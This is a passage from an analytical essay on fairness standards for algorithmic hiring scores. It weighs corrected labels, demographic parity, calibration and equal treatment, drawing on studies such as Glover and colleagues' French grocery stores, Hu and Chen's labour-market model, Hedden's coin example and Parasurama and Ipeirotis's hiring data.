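Similar gaps don't prove that the ratings are fair. McKay and McDaniel note that stereotypes may lower some ratings of Black employees while fear of discrimination claims raises others. They also cite a 1985 review in which Black and White raters each gave higher ratings to employees of their own race. Kraiger and Ford (1990), in *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, combined 25 studies and found that ratings were more closely related to measured performance for Black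 employees than for White ones. The same rating may therefore be better evidence of performance for one group than for the other. All of this research is at least twenty years old, and it covers employees, not applicants.

Objective measures can also be unfair. McKay and McDaniel included studies of police forces that had assigned Black and White officers to areas with different crime rates. An officer's arrest count would partly reflect the assignment.

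*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) measured such an effect in 34 French grocery stores. A computer set new cashiers' schedules, so the cashiers couldn't choose their managers. The researchers tested how readily each manager associated North African names with incompetence, and compared how minority and majority cashiers' work changed between managers. With more biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, scanned more slowly and took longer between customers. The most likely reason was that these managers interacted with them less. The average minority cashier ranked at the 53rd percentile overall but at the 79th on days with unbiased managers.

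The stores' records were accurate and showed no overall gap between minority and majority cashiers, so a method based on group gaps would have corrected nothing. Yet under unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9 percent more customers than majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the company had set a higher hiring bar for minorities because biased managers held down their output. In this case, an unbiased label would show a gap that is missing from the recorded label.

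It is harder to decide whether a fair target should also remove the effects of unequal preparation. McKay and McDaniel describe a 1991 study in which racial differences in ratings largely disappeared after the researchers controlled for cognitive test scores, education and experience. An employer could take this as evidence that the ratings were mostly fair, while someone who objects to unequal schooling could take it as a measure of how much a fair target should remove. Kusner and Loftus make a similar point about lending in an essay in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. If employers discriminate against disabled people, some disabled people will find it harder to repay loans, and a lender that treats all reliable repayers equally will still pass that disadvantage on.

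The choice of target also affects whether the score's predictions come true. The cashier's 6 predicts her work under her present manager. The 7 will come true only if the store changes how she is managed, and the 8 may require years of training. If the store hires based on the 7 but doesn't change how it manages cashiers, the score will overestimate how well minority cashiers perform. Correction therefore seems most justified for penalties that the employer imposes, because the employer can remove the cause as well as adjust the label.

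### Whether a corrected label assumes its answer

Critics can object that a corrected label contains the fairness judgement it was supposed to replace. An employer that chooses demographic parity in Jiang and Nachum's method is assuming that equal shares of men and women are suitable, and the method produces labels that fit this assumption. Correcting the target this way imposes demographic parity at an earlier stage. In world two, where only 30 women are suitable, the method would still raise the number labelled suitable to 50.

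The objection is weaker when the employer measures something new. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't decide in advance how many Black patients should qualify. They made a value judgement about the programme's purpose, that it should serve sick patients and not just expensive ones, and the share of qualifying patients who were Black changed as a result.

Defenders of statistical correction can reply that using the recorded labels also means assuming something, that the unfair penalty is zero. A correction at least makes its assumption explicit. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) does this by writing each suspected bias as a rule with stated probabilities. By default, it assumes that unbiased labels don't depend on group, but users can change this. Kusner and Loftus recommend checking how much the conclusions change when such assumptions are varied.

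Some assumptions can also be tested. In the example of women with and without degrees, re-weighting implies that 25 percent of the women without degrees are suitable, while the fixed mark-down implies 17 percent. To check which is closer, an employer could ask new raters, who don't know the applicants' sex, to assess a random sample of a few hundred of these women. Audit studies offer another estimate of the penalty. Testing managers' effects requires something like the French stores' schedules, which put the same cashier under different managers. No employer can observe how an applicant would have performed after a different education, so the reply does little to support corrections for differences in education.

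Even a label that passed these tests wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. Isley and colleagues show that a model trained on unbiased labels can still give an applicant a different score when only the signals of gender change.

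## The case for demographic parity

Correcting the labels requires estimating how the raters erred, which an employer may have no good way to do. Demographic parity doesn't need this estimate, because checking it requires only a count of who applied and who reached the shortlist. Raters who marked women down can distort any test that compares scores with labels, but they can't change that count. In the two-worlds example, the model that copied the records passed every test based on labels and failed only demographic parity. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity for cases like this, where flawed or biased measurement has made the label untrustworthy.

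Unequal selection rates don't prove bias, though. In the two-worlds example, the model that copied the records failed parity whether or not the raters were right. To treat the gap as a fault, an employer needs some reason to think that the groups are equally suitable, or that it should act as if they were. Defenders of parity can reply that the burden of proof lies with those who say the groups differ. If the only evidence that fewer women are suitable comes from raters whose fairness is in doubt, it seems more reasonable to start by assuming that women and men are equally suitable.

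### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, set out the assumptions behind this disagreement. They describe a decision as a path through three spaces:

- The **construct space** holds the qualities an employer would like to judge, such as how well an applicant knows the job.
- The **observed space** holds what the employer can measure, such as years of experience.
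- The **decision space** holds the outcomes, such as who reaches the shortlist.

Each space has a measure of how far apart two applicants are. The employer wants to base its decisions on the construct space but sees only the observed space, so it has to assume something about how the two are related.

One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that applicants differ about as much in the records as they do in reality. If so, a rule that treats similar records similarly also treats similar people similarly. Friedler and colleagues consider parity unfair under this assumption because parity can give equally qualified people different outcomes.

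The other assumption is "we're all equal": each group has almost the same spread of qualities in the construct space. If the records show a large gap between groups, the measurement must have created it. To quantify such distortion, Friedler and colleagues define

group skew = distortion between groups / distortion within groups.

They call a decision process non-discriminatory if there is little group skew between the construct space and the decisions.

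They prove that parity guarantees this if the groups really are equal. If the groups differ by at most ε in their real qualities, and parity keeps them within ε' of each other in the decisions, then they start and end close together, so the process can't have moved them far apart. The skew is at most max(ε, ε')/δ, where δ is a small amount of noise that prevents division by zero. The proof doesn't use the observed space, so the result holds however badly the raters distorted the records.

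Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal". On this reading, the groups may differ in ability today, but the employer should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of their local school. They use one assumption for both readings because the mathematics is the same. The moral arguments are quite different, because on the second reading the employer accepts that the gap is real.

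### When a real gap has unjust causes

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate the two readings by adding a potential space, which holds the abilities people are born able to develop. They use the term "life's bias" for whatever causes people with equal potential to end up with different abilities. In their hiring example, two groups have the same potential to become good salespeople, but one has less money. Members of the poorer group more often take odd jobs, while others can afford unpaid internships. By the time they apply, they are less skilled, and an accurate test would give them lower scores.

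The argument for parity in such a case is that it seems unfair for people to be disadvantaged by things they aren't responsible for. Applicants aren't responsible for a rater's prejudice, so a hiring decision shouldn't reflect it. They aren't responsible for growing up poor either, so if parity is the right remedy for biased measurement, it should also be the right remedy for unjust circumstances. This suggests that an employer should require parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or life's bias is unjust.

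The case for demographic parity depends on which inequalities are unjust, and philosophers disagree about that. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality that people aren't responsible for. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that come from natural talent, as long as social class doesn't shape them and the worst-off benefit. On another view, parents who read to their children do nothing unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives their children an advantage. So two employers could agree on every fact about their applicants and still disagree about whether a hiring score should meet demographic parity.

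Hertweck and colleagues ultimately reject the rule because of two counterexamples. In the first, pollution in poor neighbourhoods makes a severe disease more common among one group's babies. A prenatal therapy prevents the disease but causes migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows who needs it. The groups had equal potential and the cause of the gap is unjust, yet treating both groups at the same rate would be wrong. Every patient is better off with the accurate decision, so nobody has a complaint against it.

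The second counterexample supports parity without assuming any injustice. Rescue drones save more lives per flight in a crowded city than in the suburbs. If the drones go wherever they save the most people, a group that mostly lives in the suburbs might have a tenth of the other group's chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances here, even if nothing unjust led people to live where they do. They would balance this against the number of lives saved.

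Hiring differs from both cases. Healthy patients don't want the therapy, but most rejected applicants wanted the job, so those left less skilled by injustice may have a complaint even if the score is perfectly accurate. Everyone in a flood has the same claim to rescue, but an employer can say that being able to do a job strengthens a person's claim to it. A suitable man who loses his place because of parity also has a complaint. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) extends the framework by arguing that fairness also depends on how much an outcome benefits a person and what moral claim they have to it. If injustice caused the difference in skill, an employer seems to have a reason to favour parity, which it must weigh against the claims of the people who would lose out.

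### A temporary rule to break a cycle

Parity might also be justified by its later effects. Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, model a labour market in which a group's past results affect its members' chances of becoming qualified. The groups have the same spread of natural ability, but one starts with a worse reputation, meaning that a smaller share of its members have recently done well in skilled jobs. The model then works as follows:

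1. Each worker decides whether to invest in education. It costs less for abler workers and for members of the group with the better reputation, who have better access to resources.
2. More education makes a worker more likely to be qualified.
3. Firms hire for a temporary market on the basis of education. The parity rule applies only here, so each group's share of the hires must match its share of all workers. Firms meet the rule by setting a separate education bar for each group.
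4. The people hired choose how hard to work, which costs qualified workers less effort. Hard work makes a good result more likely.
5. Workers move to a permanent market, where firms look only at individual track records and no parity rule applies.
6. Good results raise the group's reputation, which makes education cheaper for its next generation.

Hu and Chen prove that the two groups' results eventually become equal under this rule. Parity ensures that the people hired from each group are equally able, so any difference in their results comes from a difference in qualifications. If g is the share of a group's hires who get good results and γ is the share who are qualified, then

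gap in g next period ≤ |ε| × gap in γ now, where |ε| < 1.

The gap in results is thus smaller than the gap in qualifications that caused it. If the gap in results never causes a larger gap in the next generation's qualifications, the groups converge. Hu and Chen state this condition in their proof with little argument, and it is where the model could most easily fail. As the groups converge, the rule requires less of firms, until they would meet it anyway.

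By contrast, firms that set the same education requirement for everyone can help to preserve the gap in education between the groups. Education is harder to get in the group with the worse reputation, so only its more able members meet the requirement. Fewer people from that group then get skilled jobs, and its reputation stays low.

Hu and Chen also compare where the market ends up with and without the rule. The rule leaves some workers better off and none worse off, but only if firms want more skilled workers than they can find and wages have reached their maximum. The claim that none are worse off also seems to overlook a loss for some less able workers in the favoured group, who would have got temporary jobs under a single bar but don't under parity. Hu and Chen count them as no worse off because the permanent market would have rejected them anyway.

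The comparison covers only the final state. Hu and Chen say that outcomes before then may not be fair to individuals or groups, and that other policies, such as subsidising education, might produce the same final state. The model also assumes that firms throughout the market follow the rule. One employer that adopted parity alone would probably do little for a whole group's reputation. Within these limits, the argument supports parity even when the labels are accurate, because past hiring helped create the gap they record.

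### Meeting parity with the wrong people

An employer can satisfy parity while treating individuals badly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives several examples, including one called the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each are suitable. The employer shortlists 30 suitable men, then picks 30 women at random, of whom about 15 are suitable. The shortlisting rates are equal, but after interviews the employer hires 30 men and about 15 women. It could then use its records, which show shortlisted women doing worse than shortlisted men, to justify choosing fewer women next time.

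The employer might do this carelessly or on purpose. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that an employer can disguise deliberate discrimination under several fairness standards, but most easily under parity. Friedler and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help here, because their group skew compares the overall spread of each group in the two spaces without tracking which individual ends up where. Replacing suitable women with unsuitable ones therefore leaves it unchanged.

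Friedler and colleagues reply that the trick works only if someone checks parity at the interview stage. They argue that the final hires are what matter, and counting them would reveal the difference. This answers the example well, but it means parity in a hiring score's shortlist isn't enough to show that the process is fair.

Another reply is to limit how the employer may reach parity. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proposes adjusting predictions towards parity with the least loss of accuracy, while giving consistent predictions to people who rank equally within their own group. Dwork and colleagues themselves develop a form of "fair affirmative action" that imposes parity while treating similar people as similarly as possible. Such rules would stop an employer from picking women at random. But they still rely on the model's ranking of women,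 which is also biased if raters marked mothers down more than other women.

### When the group marked down is better qualified

Parity can also be too weak a standard. If 70 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are suitable, and raters wrongly reject 20 of the suitable women, a model that copies the records shortlists 50 of each. It satisfies parity but misses 20 suitable women and no suitable men. Something similar may have been true in the French grocery stores that Glover and colleagues studied, where minority cashiers' records were equal to other cashiers' overall, even though minority cashiers did better work under unbiased managers.

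If the raters reject only 10 of the women, parity does harm. The model shortlists 60 women and 50 men, so to reach parity the employer would have to drop 10 suitable women or add 10 unsuitable men. Raters have already marked the women down, and dropping 10 more would penalise them again. Friedler and colleagues make the general point that without the "we're all equal" assumption, parity discriminates against whichever group is really better.

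This could easily happen, because parity compares applicants, and the people who apply aren't a random sample of their group. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) cites research showing that women avoid applying for male-dominated jobs because they expect discrimination. If less qualified women are deterred most easily, those who do apply will be better qualified on average than the men. In the paper's hiring data, women were 7 percent more likely than men to have a master's degree and 5 percent more likely to have attended a top-100 university, although they had 6 percent less experience. Recruiters already shortlisted women at a higher rate than men, so imposing demographic parity in a simulation reduced the share of women hired. The data don't show whether the recruiters favoured women or were right to shortlist them at a higher rate.

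### From balanced shortlists to balanced hires

Many employers aim for a more diverse shortlist and leave the final decision to managers, partly because US law restricts quotas on hiring itself. In 2016 Facebook gave its recruiters a point for each successful candidate and a bonus point if the candidate added to diversity. *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023) recounts that the managers who made the final decisions had no such incentive. Many of the candidates received no offer, and many recruiters went back to their usual methods.

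In Parasurama and Ipeirotis's 2025 model, a balanced shortlist can fail to produce balanced hires even when managers are fair. An algorithm scores every applicant and shortlists equal numbers of men and women. A manager then scores the people on the shortlist and hires everyone above a single cutoff. Men and women are equally good on average, and neither set of scores is biased. Whether the hires are balanced depends on how closely the manager's scores agree with the algorithm's.

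Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, and the employer shortlists the ten highest-scoring men and the ten highest-scoring women. These are the top third of the women but the top seventh of the men, so the women on the shortlist have lower scores on average. If the manager then hires ten people and agrees completely with the algorithm, the hires will be the ten highest-scoring applicants overall, or about seven men and three women, just as they would have been without the balancing. If the manager's scores are unrelated to the algorithm's, the women on the shortlist are as likely to impress the manager as the men, and the manager hires about five of each. Most real cases fall in between.

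Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated how close the agreement is using records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. A typical job had 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the initial screening, 7 got past the first interview and 2 received offers. They trained one model to predict recruiters' screening decisions from résumés and job descriptions, and another to predict managers' decisions at the first interview. The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.43. The researchers then simulated a balanced shortlist for jobs where women were a minority of applicants.

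| Type of job | Average correlation | Women among applicants | Women on balanced shortlist | Women after first interview (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Legal and PR | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

Balancing the shortlist raised women's estimated share of hires from 31 to 41 percent, about half of the increase on the shortlist. These figures are model estimates, not counts of people hired, and they assume that later interviews don't change the balance. The true effect might be larger, because managers' real agreement with the algorithm may be weaker than 0.43. Both sets of scores come from written applications, but managers also learn things in interviews.

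Parasurama and Ipeirotis attribute the differences between jobs mainly to correlation, and individual jobs with higher correlations tended to end up with fewer women. But in the table, finance and legal jobs start with the same share of women and finish within a point of each other, despite quite different correlations. The low figure for engineering seems to be due more to how few women applied.

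They propose choosing men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In their simulations, this produced a higher share of women than the other six methods they compared, with little loss in the quality of hires. But the companies' data contained no measure of job performance, so the researchers had to invent the quality scores. They also assume that managers don't react to the policy, and they cite research in which affirmative action led people to stereotype minority candidates as less competent.

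Requiring equal numbers of men and women on a shortlist is stricter than demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. If 70 men and 30 women apply for 20 places, parity requires choosing 14 men and 6 women. In the basic version of the model, where the groups are equally good and the scores are fair, parity doesn't require a lower bar for women, and the manager would hire both groups at the same rate whatever the correlation.

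When the labels are biased, the effect of demographic parity depends on the hiring manager. If the algorithm learned to underrate women but the manager is fair, a lower bar for women can offset the algorithm's error, and the manager has no reason to reject the women it adds to the shortlist. If the manager shares the earlier raters' prejudice, he or she will reject most of those women at the interview. An algorithm trained on managers' past decisions is especially likely to agree with their next ones, so adding parity to such a score may change the shortlist substantially but have very little effect on who is hired.

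## The case for calibration

A score that meets demographic parity may still mean different things for men and women. Suppose that seven in ten men who score 0.7 are suitable, but only five in ten women with the same score are. A manager who notices this has a reason to discount every woman's score, including the scores of suitable women. Calibration removes that reason, because a manager who knows an applicant's score learns nothing more about their suitability from their sex. With a calibrated score, a single cut-off also holds every applicant to the same standard.

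### The regression rule and its rivals

Testing specialists arrived at a similar standard in the 1960s, when the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had drawn attention to the tests that US employers and colleges used. They call the outcome that a test should predict the criterion, which is the same thing as a label. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased if its predictions of the criterion were consistently too high or too low for members of a group. To check, she fitted a regression line to each group, meaning the straight line that best predicts the criterion from the test score:

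predicted criterion = α + β × test score.

If the regression line has the same α and β in both groups, people with equal scores do equally well on average, whichever group they belong to. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three racially integrated colleges. At two, she found no significant difference between the regression lines for Black and white students. At the third, the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get, so she concluded that the test was slightly biased in their favour.

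Her rule, published in a journal in 1968, is still the profession's definition of predictive bias, as Aguinis and Culpepper note in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*. Specialists still disagree about the results of applying it. Most older studies found that tests slightly overpredicted Black students' performance, but a 2010 simulation suggested that the usual statistical procedure tends to find this pattern even where it doesn't exist. A 2020 meta-analysis found that ability tests often underpredict Hispanic applicants' performance, but a 2023 reanalysis using different data found overprediction.

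Competing rules soon followed, and Cole's *Bias in Selection* compared several of them using an invented case with 100 minority applicants, 400 majority applicants and 100 places. The same regression line fits both groups, but minority applicants score lower on average. If selected, 31 percent of minority applicants could succeed, compared with 50 percent of majority applicants.

| Rule | What it requires | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
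|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Select the people with the highest predicted criterion | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | Select each group in proportion to the share who could succeed | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | Give people who could succeed the same chance in each group | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington | Decide how much extra a minority hire is worth, then select on that basis (here a bonus of 0.5) | 20% | 20% |

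Computer scientists now call Cole's rule equal opportunity. She argued that an applicant who could do the job deserves the same chance as any other such applicant, and that if a test predicts badly for one group, the institution should bear the consequences. Under the regression rule, the applicants bear them, because a weak test gives nearly everyone in the group a middling prediction, so few reach a high cut-off. In another of her cases, the regression rule selected no minority applicants, although 16 percent could have succeeded. Equal opportunity selected 17 percent of them, and the expected success rate among everyone selected fell only from 81 to 75 percent.

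In the table's example, equal opportunity sets the cutoff score at −0.02 for minority applicants and 0.81 for majority applicants. A defender of the regression rule can reply that a minority applicant who scores 0 is then selected while a majority applicant who scores 0.8 is rejected, even though the test is equally accurate for both and the majority applicant is more likely to succeed.

Darlington put the conflict into a single set of formulas in 1971, which Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) set out in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. Let r(A,S) be the correlation between group and score, and define r(A,Y) and r(S,Y) in the same way. The formulas state how large r(A,S) should be:

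- Cleary's rule: r(A,Y) / r(S,Y)
- Thorndike's rule: r(A,Y)
- a third rule, which Cole's satisfies: r(A,Y) × r(S,Y)
- demographic parity: 0.

If the correlation is 0.2 between group and criterion and 0.5 between score and criterion, the four rules call for correlations between group and score of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first three values converge as the test becomes more accurate. As it becomes less accurate, Cleary's rule allows a larger gap between the groups' scores, while the third rule allows a smaller one. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the match between these formulas and modern fairness standards is exact only when the variables are normally distributed.

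The rules also apply to different things. Cleary was judging a test, which many institutions might use in different ways, while Thorndike and Cole were judging how an institution used a test to select people. Much of the modern argument for calibration relies on this distinction.

### People, coins and rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) considers eleven statistical standards proposed as requirements of fairness. The impossibility theorems show that a useful score usually can't meet them all. Many scholars conclude that some unfairness is inevitable, but Hedden thinks that most of the standards aren't requirements of fairness. To show this, he describes a plainly fair prediction that fails ten of them.

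Each person in a population gets a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The best way to predict whose coin will land heads is to use the label as the score and predict heads whenever the score is above 0.5, regardless of which room the person is in.

Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, the results are as follows.

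| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct among those predicted to get heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Heads people wrongly predicted to get tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Tails people wrongly predicted to get heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The rooms have equal base rates, yet the predictions fail demographic parity, equal opportunity and every other standard on the list except calibration. This happens because room A contains mostly clear cases and room B contains borderline ones. Something similar could happen in hiring if one group's applicants were mostly very strong or very weak and the other's were mostly average.

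Passing this test doesn't prove that fairness requires calibration. Hedden's argument for requiring it is that the same uncalibrated score is different evidence about different people. If 0.7 corresponds to one chance of success for men and another for women, the score seems to treat them differently because of their group. He adds that fairness may require only that a given score correspond to the same chance in both groups, even if that chance differs from the score. On that view, a score that is 0.05 too low for everyone would be inaccurate but not unfair.

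On this view, an employer that dislikes the results of a calibrated score should usually change something other than the score. Hedden compares this to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. It may be better to keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes than to complicate the charge. Likewise, an employer could leave the score alone and use different cut-offs, or help to train the group that is behind. He accepts that sometimes nobody can make the better change, and that there may then be good reason to modify a fair score.

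The obvious objection is that rooms aren't like races or sexes. Hedden agrees that nobody has been oppressed for being in room B and that being there doesn't affect anyone's coin, but he replies that a single fair case that violates a standard is enough to show that the standard isn't always necessary. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a response she wrote with three colleagues, which argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness standards. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a hiring score is based on what happened to other people who resembled the applicant. Hedden's example therefore leaves open whether predictions like hiring scores must meet a standard such as equal opportunity.

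Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose keeping part of calibration through a weaker condition called spanning. Every calibrated score meets this condition. Unlike calibration, spanning is compatible with equal error rates in more than trivial cases.

Even people who favour calibration agree that it isn't enough to make a score fair. Goel writes in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that calibration is generally desirable but provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable. For example, an employer could give every woman a score of 0.3 because 30 percent of women are suitable, and the scores would be calibrated. If the employer scored men carefully and shortlisted everyone above 0.5, it would shortlist many men and no women.

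### A fair committee that fails calibration

Lippert-Rasmussen criticizes the idea that fairness requires calibration at all, testing it on ordinary hiring in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee reads the applications without regard to gender. For both men and women, it correctly judges 90 percent of qualified applicants and 90 percent of unqualified ones.

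| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Qualified people among those who pass | 162 of 194 (84%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |

An audit study that changed the names on the applications would find no bias. But men who pass and women who pass have very different chances of being qualified, so the committee fails calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would see nothing unfair in how it judged the applicants. If they are right, and if a computer that reached the same verdicts would be no less fair than the committee, then fairness doesn't require a hiring score to be calibrated either.

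He supports this by imagining that the committee starts giving men extra points for being men. If the bonus is small, a man who passes is still more likely to be qualified than a woman who passes. Someone who thinks fairness requires calibration would have to say that men are still the victims of bias, even though the committee now openly favours them.

Lippert-Rasmussen also uses an argument from Long (2020), who defends calibration in *Fairness in machine learning*. Long argues that unequal error rates don't give anyone grounds to complain about a procedure if the same person would have got the same score had they belonged to the other group. Lippert-Rasmussen applies this to an unqualified man whom the committee turned down. The man would have had the same 10 percent chance of passing by mistake if he had been a woman with the same application. So if Long's argument shows that fairness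 doesn't require equal error rates, it seems to show that fairness doesn't require calibration either.

A defender of calibration could object that the committee gives verdicts, not probabilities. Strictly speaking, it fails equal positive predictive value, one of the ten standards that Hedden rejects, rather than calibration. However, the problem returns if the employer turns the verdicts into scores. Without using gender, it would have to give everyone who passed the same score, 180/260 or about 0.69, which is too low for the men and too high for the women. A calibrated score would be 0.84 for the men and 0.27 for the women. If the employer then filled fewer than 194 places in order of score, it would hire only men and turn away all 18 qualified women who had passed.

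Hedden discusses a similar conflict, in which the coins have no labels but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. Only a score that uses the room can be calibrated. If fairness can't require both calibration and ignoring people's groups, he is inclined to keep calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen draws the opposite conclusion about hiring, because the uncalibrated committee is the one that ignores gender. Better information about each applicant would ease the conflict. When an employer can't get it, the choice seems to depend on whether we care more about what the employer can learn from a score or about each applicant's chances.

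In a later version of the argument, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) accepts that a lack of calibration can still be a good sign of unfairness when something other than a difference in base rates causes it. In his example, he also stipulates who is really qualified, which an employer with biased records doesn't know.

### What is the score calibrated to?

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, with the same spread of merit. Let m be an applicant's merit, the unbiased label, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters record men's merit correctly but take d = 0.1 off every woman's mark. (Here d is a number of points, not the share of people marked down, as it was earlier.) To keep things simple, assume that the application reveals merit exactly. Then

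recorded label = m for men, and m − 0.1 for women.

If an employer trains a model on these records using gender, or features that fully reveal it, the model can fit each group's records separately. A man of merit m then scores m, and a woman of merit m scores m − 0.1. A woman of merit 0.7 therefore scores 0.6, the same as a man of merit 0.6. This score is perfectly calibrated against the records in both groups, because the women who score 0.6 have an average recorded label of 0.6, as do the men.

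If instead the model has no information about gender, it can only predict the average record at each level of merit. Half of the applicants at every level are women, so

score = ½ × m + ½ × (m − 0.1) = m − 0.05.

This score lowers everyone by 0.05. It ranks all the applicants correctly, and a man and a woman of equal merit always get the same score. But it fails calibration against the records:

| | Man of merit 0.7 | Woman of merit 0.7 |
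|---|---|---|
| Recorded label | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Score fitted to each group's records | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Score without gender | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Recorded label minus score without gender | +0.05 | −0.05 |

An auditor who trusted the records would conclude that the second score underrates men by 0.05 and overrates women by 0.05. The standard correction is to add 0.05 to the men's scores and subtract 0.05 from the women's, which produces the first score, including the raters' full penalty. So when the records are biased, checking calibration against them favors a score that reproduces the bias over one that avoids it.

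The example doesn't depend on equal numbers of men and women. If a share w of applicants at every level of merit are women, the score without gender is m − wd. With 20 percent women, it would lower everyone by only 0.02 and still rank them correctly. Compared with the records, it would seem to underrate men by 0.02 and overrate women by 0.08. A more important assumption is that the application contains no clues to gender. The real applications in Isley and colleagues' experiment contained enough clues for nearly the whole penalty to carry over into the scores.

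The same pattern might explain some of the evidence on tests. When Cleary found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades at one college, she took this as bias in their favour. But if the college's graders had marked Black students down, a fair test would also have overpredicted their grades. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may be biased, but less so than the grades. The regression lines alone can't show which explanation is right.

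A defender of calibration can reply that these objections show a problem with the target, not with the standard. Calibration should compare the score with merit, and the first score fails that test because women who score 0.6 have a merit of 0.7. The second score is 0.05 too low for everyone, so a given score implies the same merit in both groups, which meets Hedden's weaker condition. Adding 0.05 to every score makes it fully calibrated. Calibration therefore picks out the right score when the label is right. The defender can add that equal opportunity is just as misleading when an employer checks it against biased labels.

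This reply justifies calibration as an ideal, but an employer that has only the biased records can't check a score's calibration against accurate labels. A calibration check counts in a score's favour only if the employer has some independent reason to trust the label.

### Criterion bias

Testing specialists have known about this problem for decades and call it criterion bias. Thorndike complained in 1971 that earlier discussions had treated the available criterion as a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". Dwyer and Wild (1978), in *Sex Bias in Selection*, challenged the same assumption in college admissions models and proposed evaluating the criterion as well as the test. In employment, the usual criterion is a supervisor's rating. SIOP, the main professional body for industrial psychologists, includes a study of bias in such ratings in the reading list of its teaching text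 *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024).

The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), written for a US military project on measuring job performance, holds that the value of a study comparing test scores with performance depends above all on whether the performance measure is valid, and only secondarily on how closely the two are related. It uses the term "criterion contamination" for anything irrelevant that affects the measure, such as the influence of race, gender or appearance on ratings.

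According to the National Research Council, contamination does the most harm when the irrelevant influence is correlated with the features used to make the prediction. The raters' penalty was the same for both scores above, for example, but it changed the ranking only when the model's features indicated who was a woman.

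## The case for equal treatment of individuals

A model can reproduce the raters' penalty only if its features reveal who belongs to the group the raters marked down. One response is to stop an applicant's group from affecting their score at all, so that a woman's application would get the same score if a man had sent it.

The moral argument for treating individuals equally starts with the complaint a rejected applicant could make. Suppose a woman misses the shortlist and learns that a man's name on the same application would have put her on it. The employer can't answer that it shortlisted men and women at equal rates, because that helped other women and not her. Nor can it answer that women with her score are less often suitable, because she is responsible only for her own application. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, point out that an employer could satisfy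 a rule about average effects while discriminating strongly against half of the applicants and in favour of the other half.

Equal treatment also requires less knowledge than the other standards. In the two-worlds example, the employer didn't know whether its raters had wrongly rejected 20 suitable women or none. Either way, changing the name on an application shouldn't change its score.

The main drawback of equal treatment is lower accuracy. If applications leave out something that matters and differs between groups, an employer could predict better by taking group into account. Defenders of equal treatment accept this loss of accuracy because they think it is wrong to mark someone down for what other members of her group are like. The standard also guarantees little on its own, since an employer that assigned scores at random would meet it.

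### What applicants think of blind algorithms

Many people seem to find blindness intuitively fair. Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, a working paper published by the Brookings Institution, asked 575 full-time US workers to imagine finding a suitable job advertisement. It included a notice that algorithms helped to screen applicants and were designed to be fair. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions:

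- The control version said nothing more.
- The blind version said that the algorithms did not consider characteristics such as race, gender and age.
- The demographic parity version said that Black and white applicants had similar rates of selection for interview.
- The equal opportunity version said the same about qualified Black and white applicants.

Participants then rated the procedure's fairness on a five-item scale from 1 to 5. The blind version averaged 3.57, equal opportunity 3.39, the control 3.35 and parity 3.31. Morse and colleagues had expected the blind version to seem the least fair of the three fairness approaches.

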